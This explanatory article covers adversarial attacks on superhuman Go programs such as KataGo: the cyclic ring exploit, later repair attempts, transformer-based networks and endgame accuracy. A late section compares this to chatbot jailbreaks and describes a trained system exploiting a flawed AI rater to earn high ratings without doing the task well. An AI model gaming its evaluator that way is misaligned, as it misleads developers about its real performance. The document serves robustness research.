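In most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. FAR AI gives the estimates from a different game, in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

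| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The swings came during a ko fight. Each ko threat and its answer may have pushed the capture beyond the reach of KataGo's search, making the ring look safe again for a few moves. The adversary won by 140.5 points. The adversary's estimates usually change more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident, even though its network is much smaller.

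### Why search fails to save the ring

Search made the passing exploit almost useless because the exact result was only two moves away. The capture of a ring takes more moves to reach. In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, Wang and colleagues found an average of 6.4 moves between its last chance to win and the capture. In games with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4.

The network evaluates nearly every position leading up to the capture as a win for KataGo. Until the search reaches the capture itself, a move that saves the ring therefore looks no better than one that gains a point or two elsewhere.

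The search also gives few visits to the moves that would reveal the danger. When all the moves look about equally good, the selection rule divides the visits roughly in proportion to the network's prior probabilities. As with ladders, the chance of following the whole line falls with every move. If the capture takes four moves with a prior of 10% each, only one visit in 10,000 follows them all. A search with 4,096 visits would probably never reach the capture. A much longer search would reach it and shift its visits towards that line, but it would then also have to check each of KataGo's possible defences.

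To measure how much search would be enough, Pelrine picked ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched those positions again for longer.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

More search helps, but the amount needed varies a lot. In another position, the capture was only three moves away, yet KataGo chose a losing move when it searched a million visits. It found a winning move at 2.5 million.

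The adversary in these ten games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and learned to set traps that take longer to close. Pelrine took five positions from games in which this version beat KataGo at a million visits per move. Given a billion visits, around a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

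### Win rates and KataGo's strength

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches. KataGo played without the patch against passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's estimated strength | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | weak professional | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | much stronger than the best humans | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | stronger still | 41 of 50 |
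| 10 million | far beyond the best humans | 36 of 50 |

With the patch and 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 95.7% of its games, so the patch was not responsible for the weakness. The two samples of 50 games are small, so the true rates could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Even so, searching 10 million visits is not a practical defence, because it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

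KataGo had not played enough humans at these settings for a direct rating, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They started with ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against professionals and assumed that ELF would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, who was then rated 3,845. They then used games between programs to compare ELF with KataGo. This method gives a rating of about 2,740 for KataGo's raw network and about 4,500 for KataGo with 512 visits. The best human could expect to win roughly one game in 44 against the 512-visit version.

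These rating estimates are uncertain because twenty straight wins show with 95% confidence only that ELF would win at least about 83% of such games, and because the method assumes that rating differences measured between different pairs of players can be added. But the ratings could be several hundred points too high without changing the conclusion for 4,096 visits.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, which is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and more than a hundred times that used for the passing exploit. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

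For a long time, it was unclear whether the attack would work. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research, a member of the team recalled that they considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because they had idle GPUs. A few days later, the win rate rose sharply. The adversary's first reliable method against the raw network was to leave many stones in atari around a large group that was running out of liberties. This almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary later switched to rings, and it started to beat KataGo consistently at that level of search only towards the end of training.

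When the attack fails, the adversary usually loses heavily because it has given up most of the board to prepare the trap. The defeats in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* range from 127.5 to 282.5 points. Pelrine examined ten losses and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo escape, partly because it predicted KataGo's replies from the raw network and so sometimes expected KataGo to leave the ring undefended for another turn.

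### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two programs it had never trained against. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 40,000 | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |

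At these settings, both programs won more than half their games against KataGo with 128 visits, so they were probably stronger than any human. According to FAR AI's *Transfer*, the adversary exploits a weakness that the programs share. But the adversary's low win rates could mean either that the other programs evaluate rings better or that the adversary is bad at getting them to form one.

The evidence favours the second explanation. In the comments on a February 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported testing Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on positions with rings. All three programs misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did.

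An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought the adversary had memorised KataGo's habits. A program that is far ahead has many moves that win about equally well, and different programs choose different ones. Another program may break the ring or connect it to safety by accident. The commenter added that the adversary often makes mistakes even after reaching a winning position, which KataGo happens not to punish but another program might.

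The attack also worked poorly on one of KataGo's own early networks. Pelrine had noticed that this network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do. He suggested that it had resisted the adversary's earlier method because some of those moves happened to save the group under attack.

People adapted the attack to other programs more successfully. By the time the paper appeared, they had used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (another open program) and FineArt (a strong Chinese program).

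### Kellin Pelrine's games

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He was one level below the top amateur rank, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the American Go Association. FAR AI's *Human games* lists his opponents.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |
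| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005 | even games on KGS | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones for the program | won at each handicap |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program then available to play on KGS. Its operator had no connection with the research team. Pelrine lost one even game, in which he captured the ring but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

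Against KataGo, Pelrine played White and had his inner group in place by move 36. At move 95, KataGo's best local move was to fill the gap in its ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in that area could no longer escape.

The nine-stone game is the most striking, because a top professional with that head start would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. JBXKata005 played Black, and its extra stones also meant that it surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning. At move 141, Pelrine's outer wall still had so many gaps that the program could easily have made two eyes or captured important white stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

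These results show that the attack is a general plan that does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. Pelrine had to apply it to new positions, against opponents whose networks he could not consult. Carrying it out still takes some skill, because the inner group has to survive long enough, the wall has to hold, and the player has to be doing well enough on the rest of the board that capturing the ring decides the game.

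### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, won both of his games against the final adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games over a month on the Go server KGS, where it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. It predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have lost it some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

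KataGo easily beats novices, even ones who know an exploit. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a novice on the team also beat the earlier passing adversary but could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's strategy.

The three players therefore form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors. Let A, K and N be the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and the novice. On any scale where the higher-rated player is the favourite,

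A > K, because the adversary usually beats KataGo,

K > N, because KataGo beats the novice,

N > A, because the novice beats the adversary.

No three Elo ratings satisfy all of these conditions. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits implies a lead of about 620 points, which would make the adversary by far the strongest player ever rated. But its games on KGS put it near the bottom of the scale. Each rating fits the adversary's results against one set of opponents and is badly wrong for the other. Pelrine's wins over KataGo suggest a similar loop, since top professionals would presumably beat him but lose to KataGo.

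Researchers had expected such loops to matter less among strong players. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first usually beats the third. Ratings may still work well among players who all try to play good Go, but ratings from ordinary games don't predict what a player trained only to beat one opponent can do.

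### The dispute over "superhuman"

In 2022 Wang and colleagues called the Go programs they attacked "professional-level" in the title of their paper. They changed this to "superhuman" in 2023, after improving the attack and showing that it worked even when KataGo used much more search. Others argued from the same results that the programs were not superhuman.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that KataGo gets into positions that a weak human player could win and then loses them, and that a strong amateur can make this happen repeatedly. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Marcus quotes this remark in *David beats Go-liath* and adds that the "deep" in deep learning refers to layers in a network, not to depth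 of understanding.

The forum post's title originally described Go as "unsolved" again, and several readers objected. Nobody had solved Go, and a program can be superhuman without playing perfectly. The poster didn't think the word was confusing in practice, but changed the title because readers' votes clearly favored the objection.

A more serious objection was that humans had not found the exploit. One commenter pointed out that the attack came from a program much like KataGo, trained with roughly 7% to 14% as much computation. Engadget made the same qualification in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it for study, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

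The poster replied that if a computer or a friend finds a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite chess opening and you use it to beat him, you have still won the game. The commenter thought this was less obvious if you had first practised millions of times against an exact simulation of Carlsen. The poster argued that nobody can memorise that many variations, so whatever the computer finds has to be simple enough for a person to learn and apply in new positions, which is what learning strategy normally involves.

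A computer's role in finding the attack matters for who deserves credit and explains why the programs kept their reputation for so long. It doesn't make the programs harder to beat now, because anyone strong enough can learn the attack from published games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

The other reply is that the exploit leaves KataGo's strength in ordinary games unchanged. Commenting on the forum post, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 report in Scientific American, he called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR AI, told the same reporter that his team had started to say "typically superhuman".

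Average-case and worst-case performance are different quantities. If a program meets opponent i in a share qᵢ of its games and wins a share wᵢ of those, then

average-case win rate = Σ qᵢwᵢ

worst-case win rate = the smallest wᵢ.

Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against people who use the cyclic attack. If one opponent in a thousand uses it, KataGo's average win rate is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.03, or about 98.9%, even though its worst case is 3%. If more opponents use the attack, the average falls even though the program hasn't changed.

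A professional who studies openings with KataGo can rely on its average strength, but someone who bets on it against an unknown opponent has to consider its worst-case performance.

A fair worst-case comparison with people is harder because nobody knows how exploitable the best humans are. Nobody can freeze a human champion and play a million training games against the copy. But a champion who lost a large ring of stones in one game would surely watch for the same trick in the next, while JBXKata005 lost to it repeatedly.

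## Attempts to repair the weakness, 2023 to 2026

KataGo improves only by training on suitable positions, so David Wu began adding positions with rings of stones to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR AI tested the resulting program and two defences of their own. All three defended programs nearly always beat the original cyclic adversary but lost to newly trained versions of the attack.

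Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that avoids any losing mistake an ordinary player would avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably after a small amount of training. They measured the computation used for an attack as a percentage of the computation used to train the victim. Repeating the victim's entire training would use 100% and produce an opponent that wins half the games.

### KataGo's training on rings

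At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that imitated the adversary's rings. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and as the project added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The repairs to KataGo worked well against the original adversary. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without any search. The December 2023 network never lost to it in Tseng and colleagues' tests. But each time researchers trained an adversary further against a newer network, the adversary started winning again.

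| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's wins | Attack's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no training on rings | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
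| May 2024 | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original attack's training compute is 10% of KataGo's here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate for KataGo. They also estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks are already superhuman at 64 visits, so every row for those networks describes a superhuman program.

The computation totals for the attacks include training the earlier adversary that each attack started from. Someone who already has that adversary needs much less computation. The big-ring attack took only 293 more days on one V100 GPU, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

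The May 2024 network lost more often than the December one, although it had trained on more rings. The two networks faced different attacks, so this doesn't show that the extra training made it weaker. At 65,536 visits, the big-ring attack also beat the December network more often than the continuous attack did, winning 35% of games compared with 27%.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training, and these two attacks mostly stopped working. By May, the continuous attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

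### The gift attack

The gift attack does not use a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. Here is a simplified example in a corner, with KataGo as Black:

```
3   W  W  B  .  .
2   W  W  B  B  .
1   .  B  .  B  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Suppose the white group continues upwards, has one eye there and cannot escape. It can't make a second eye in the corner against correct play, so it is dead and Black can safely ignore it. But if Black plays a1, the two black stones have only one liberty, and White captures both by playing c1.

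Black would now like to play at b1 and capture the stone at c1. That would leave a single black stone at b1, with a1 and c1 empty, which repeats the position before Black's gift. Superko forbids this, so Black has to play elsewhere first. White then fills b1, and a1 becomes the second eye. Under the simple ko rule, Black could retake immediately, and the gift would neither harm nor help Black.

FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206, KataGo gave away pairs of stones several times without serious harm. At move 344 it did so next to a large dead group, which came back to life. The same thing happened on the other side of the board at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

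KataGo trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. But Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he switched superko rules. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes superko irrelevant. He suspects that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless but did not learn the rare exception.

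The mistake the gift attack exploits shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of a ring of stones. The attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits.

### New rings, and games played by hand

Tseng and colleagues named the continuous attack after its training, in which they regularly replaced the victim with KataGo's latest network. Its rings vary less than the original adversary's, and its stones inside the ring nearly always form the same pattern. KataGo's training had apparently left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary relied on one that still worked. The big-ring attack builds a larger, oblong ring and leaves the stones around it plenty of liberties, so KataGo has to detect the danger earlier.

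Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with the original attack, also learned the new attacks. All of these games were against the December 2023 network.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Pelrine's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | won, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Continuous | 512 | won after more than 20 failures |
| Big ring | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |

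The gift attack is hard to play by hand against a program that searches, because a person can't easily control how KataGo divides its search. The attack works only if KataGo searches the corner enough to select the move that gives away the stones, but not enough to find what happens next.

In his win with the continuous attack, Pelrine added a second threat. His move 277 threatened to cut off some stones attached to the ring and took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the attached stones. It could still have saved the ring at move 280 and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere. Pelrine thinks it helped that his threat was a natural, valuable move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring.

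### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues automated this process by training an attacker and a defender in turn, starting with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

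KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. The adversary's games therefore supplied

0.18 / (0.18 + 2 × 0.82) ≈ 10%

of the training data for the policy head. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, but rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds, it could also beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. It was only slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

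Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against three new attacks. One continued training the previous round's adversary. The other two started from versions of the original adversary and never trained against the defenders from earlier rounds.

| Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's wins | Attack's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
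| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All three attacks use rings. The ninth-round adversary keeps a small, diamond-shaped group inside the ring. Adversaries from other rounds use larger inner groups, or groups with ko fights, and place the rings in different parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences minor for a human, who could defend against all of them by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties.

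The atari attack leads KataGo to build a ring with several bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. A bamboo joint is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the empty points, the owner can play at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaves many of its own stones in atari, and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's second-to-last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari instead.

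The stalling attack starts by passing several times and then builds a more ordinary ring.

When KataGo played with 512 visits, the atari and stalling adversaries used slightly more, but their wins don't depend on searching more. The stalling adversary won as often with 64 visits as with 600.

The repeated training had some success, because two of the three new attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues don't conclude that the defender is safe from similar attacks at that level. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its win rate suddenly rose. The ninth-round adversary trained only against KataGo with up to 512 visits, but it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

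The ninth-round adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never trained against that network. The hand-written positions and the nine rounds of training had therefore left some of the same weaknesses unfixed.

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders. Once an attack was known, training KataGo against it took relatively little compute, but KataGo could train only on attacks that someone had already found.

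### A vision transformer in place of convolution

Every program known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack used a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a type of transformer developed for images. Their network divides the board into squares of 2 × 2 points and has 16 layers and about 29 million weights. They trained it from scratch through self-play, because training on KataGo's games might have passed on KataGo's mistakes.

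The vision transformer's estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. At 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974. A faster, slightly weaker version reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and, according to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger opening, which early versions of KataGo had also misjudged.

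The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits and found this easier than any of his wins over the December 2023 KataGo.

The attack took a lot of computation by the standard of the other experiments. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary needed 409 GPU-days, 73% as much, on top of its earlier training. Including that earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker could find it from scratch with little computation.

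Tseng and colleagues also built a position by hand on an 11 × 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, search corrected most of the mistake in the original position.

For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It learned faster than a small transformer and was also vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack does not depend on anything specific to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original attack at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which may mean transformers are slightly more resistant.

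### Mixing convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a paper that appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. ResTNet's developers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan first trained several six-block designs by self-play on a 9 × 9 board. An all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks, and an all-transformer network won 39.9%. The best mixture had a transformer block after every two convolutional blocks and won 60.8%.

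For the full board, they trained two ten-block networks on one million games between strong human players. One used only convolution and the other was a mixture. They took 24 openings from the original adversary's games, each with a ring already on the board, and had each network play each opening 30 times against that adversary.

| Test | Convolution only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost from the ring openings | 70.44% | 23.91% |
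| Mean squared error in predicting whether rings survive | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders classified correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

Losses fell sharply, but the mixed network still often misjudged the rings. It predicts the owner of each point on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A network that always predicted 0, indicating complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1. The mixed network's error was about the same, at 1.07, while the convolutional network usually predicted the wrong owner with high confidence.

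For the ladder test, the researchers kept each network's weights fixed and trained a small additional output to predict whether the threatened stones escape. The stones escaped in half the cases, and predictions too close to the middle of the scale counted as wrong. The mixed network's higher score shows that it had more usable information about ladders, but not that it plays them correctly in games.

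The ResTNet ring test used the original adversary, without further training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against that adversary, but lost most of its games after the adversary had trained against it. Starting with a ring on the board makes the test harder for ResTNet, because the adversary does not have to get its opponent to build one. But a retrained adversary might find rings that ResTNet still evaluates incorrectly, and nobody has reported trying this.

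### What causes the weakness

Convolution cannot be the whole cause, since the vision transformer has the same weakness. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the FAR AI researchers' summary of their work on defences, had suspected convolution but wrote that he now appeared to be wrong. He added that the attack on the transformer looks different from the original. The new attack still captures a ring, though. The ResTNet results suggest that a network's design can at least affect how often it makes the mistake.

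Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore strategies that both sides consider bad. But the convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment learned from human games and still lost 70% of games from the ring openings. The network was small and the positions were difficult, so some of those losses may have had other causes. Large rings are also rare in human games, however, so the weakness may come from a shortage of examples in both human games and self-play.

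Training on more examples has reduced the weakness but not removed it. By the end of the nine rounds, KataGo had played thousands of games against opponents that built rings, and it still misjudged new rings. It could still beat all the earlier adversaries, so forgetting doesn't explain the mistakes.

One reason is that rings can differ in many ways. Wu lists the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the inner group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. An adversary needs to find only one combination that KataGo misjudges, and once it starts winning, it doesn't need to find others.

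A player who knows how to count liberties does not need to practice on every shape of group, but Wu thinks KataGo learned a counting method that fails when a group forms a ring. In his explanation, the network starts somewhere in the group and follows the connected stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network keeps going around and counts the same liberties again. If a ring has two liberties and the network goes around three times, it counts six, and a group about to die looks safe.

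In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his theory, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. The altered position on the 11 × 11 board also fits his theory, because breaking the ring corrected the transformer's evaluation, but neither test shows what the network calculates.

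These explanations are compatible. The faulty method gives the right answer in almost every ordinary game, so training rarely corrects it. When training adds a few kinds of ring, the network can learn exceptions for those and keep using the faulty method for the rest. That would explain why each defence stopped the known attacks but not the next one. Training on more varied rings might eventually make a general method easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. The experiments do not rule this out, because the nine rounds of defence used only about 1% as much computation as KataGo's original training.

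Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to train attacks, so that a defender can practise against many more kinds. They also suggest changing self-play itself, for example by training against a varied population of opponents.

### Are KataGo's current networks still vulnerable?

As of December 2026, no published test appears to show whether KataGo's newest networks are still vulnerable. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger 28-block networks that KataGo began releasing that month, because their modified version of the program could not run them without more engineering work. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against KataGo's 2026 transformers either.

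KataGo's rising ratings don't show whether it can still be exploited, because they come from games between its own networks. Until 2024, every update to its training stopped the known attacks, but further training of the adversary produced another that worked. An attacker could therefore probably still beat the current networks, perhaps with more effort. This is only a guess, because those networks are stronger, have had two more years of training and, in the case of the transformers, have a different design.

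### What the results may mean for other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an unusually easy place to build a robust AI system. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the first attack to defend against was already known. Ordinary strength and robustness also do not fundamentally conflict, because a perfect player would have both. If simple defences fail even in Go, the researchers expect robustness to be harder to achieve in systems that do more varied work.

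Adam Gleave, a co-author, applied this argument to chatbots in his interview with Scientific American. He thought researchers were unlikely to soon fix jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules, if they could not fix a similar problem in Go.

The comparison has limits. In these experiments, attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen program and consult its network throughout. A company that runs a chatbot can limit how often people use it, watch for attacks and update the system while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that change during an attack. Developers can also give a chatbot written instructions or let it refuse a request, but they can't give KataGo a written explanation of rings, and it has to keep choosing moves.

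These differences could make other systems easier to defend in practice, but attackers can share a successful prompt, just as Pelrine studied an adversary's games and then won without a computer's help. Developers have also released the weights of many language models, so some attackers can practise on a frozen copy.

The researchers' earlier post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, warns about the common practice of training one AI system with ratings from another. If the system that gives the ratings has a weakness like KataGo's, the system in training can earn high ratings by exploiting it instead of doing the task well. Training would then work like the search for a Go exploit, even if nobody intended an attack.

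One commenter on the post agreed that the lack of robustness matters but doubted that it causes serious trouble in this kind of training. He expected the main effect to be that developers would need more training examples to get the same result. The Go experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because the adversaries were trained only to win and the victims could not adapt during an attack. When a system is trained on ratings, developers can check its work and correct the system that rates it, so the outcome depends partly on whether they notice an exploit before the system being trained learns to rely on it.

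## How far the best programs are from perfect play, 2024 to 2026

The attackers of 2022 to 2024 looked for KataGo's worst mistakes. It is harder to measure how much KataGo loses in ordinary play, because nobody knows the correct moves on the full board. Researchers have exact answers only for very small boards and some endgames. Handicap games against people and deep analysis of the 9 × 9 board give rougher estimates.

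### Endgames with exact answers

Late in a game, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that no longer affect one another. In the 1990s, Martin Müller wrote a solver that analyses each area separately and then combines the results, so it can solve endgames more than 60 moves long. A program that searches the whole board in one tree has to consider every order in which the moves in these areas can be played. Ten areas with three moves each allow up to 4 × 10^24 orders.

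Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used this solver to check KataGo's moves. They started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and can win by half a point, so a one-point mistake loses the game. They also used versions of the same problems with more clearly separated areas, 126 positions from games that the solver played perfectly, and 371 simpler positions with some of the areas removed.

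| Positions | Number | Small network, no search | Large network, no search | Large network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book problems | 22 | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| Modified book problems | 22 | 36% | 62% | 77% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78% | 94% | 98% |
| With areas removed | 371 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The percentages show how often KataGo chose a move that keeps the best possible result. The last two sets are easier because several moves usually work, often four to ten, compared with only one or two in the book problems.

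A rating from whole games is a poor guide to accuracy in these endgames. The small network has 6 blocks and the large one 18. They are almost 6,400 points apart on KataGo's own rating scale, so the small network would essentially never win a game between them. Without search, though, the small network solved 40% of the book problems and the large one 58%.

Husna and Müller then doubled the amount of search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The small network kept improving and solved about 60% of the book problems. The large network improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that some of its correct choices were luck. In one problem with a single winning move, different searches chose three different losing moves, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to one of them. In another, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched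 longer. It had given the winning and losing moves similarly high chances of winning, so extra visits didn't help it tell them apart.

### Why long corridors are difficult

Many of the mistakes in simple endgames involved long corridors. Suppose Black's territory includes a dead-end corridor of n empty points, and White can push in from the open end. If Black closes it, Black keeps n − 1 points. If White pushes in one step, a corridor of n − 1 points remains. Under territory scoring, the corridor's average value v lies halfway between these two results:

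v(n) = ½ × [(n − 1) + v(n − 1)], with v(1) = 0.

By closing the corridor, Black gains (n − 1) − v(n), which works out to

1 − 1/2^(n−1).

Closing a corridor gains Black 0.5 points if its length is two, 0.75 for three, 0.875 for four and about 0.94 for five. Black should therefore close the longest one first, although closing a corridor of five gains only 0.06 points more than closing one of four. When the board has many corridors, these fractions can decide who gets the last point. According to Husna and Müller, KataGo's network has not learned the correct order and often ranks a simple capture higher, even though it is worth slightly less.

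In the simplest set of positions, the solver could identify the most valuable kind of move in 345 cases. The large network chose a winning move in all of them, but it chose a move of the most valuable kind in only 73%, or 74% with 100 visits. KataGo's training rewards winning much more than extra points, so small differences between winning moves have little effect on it.

Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver with 500 visits per move. Starting from the positions in the perfect games, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. It had chosen correctly in about 98% of these positions when tested on one move at a time, but small error rates add up over a game. A player facing six difficult decisions in a row, with a 98.3% chance of getting each one right, would keep the win only 90% of the time.

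Strong programs for other games have made similar mistakes. When researchers solved the seed-capturing game Awari, they found that two top programs thought to be nearly perfect had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

The Go endgame problems in the book are a severe test because they depend on a single point, so a program can fail many of them and still lose very few points in an ordinary game. The solver also can't check the middle game, where large groups fight and the board does not divide into independent areas.

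### The 9 × 9 opening books

KataGo's opening books cover positions from earlier in the game. An opening book is a stored tree of positions that the program has evaluated in advance. A KataGo network specially trained on 9 × 9 produced the books for that board.

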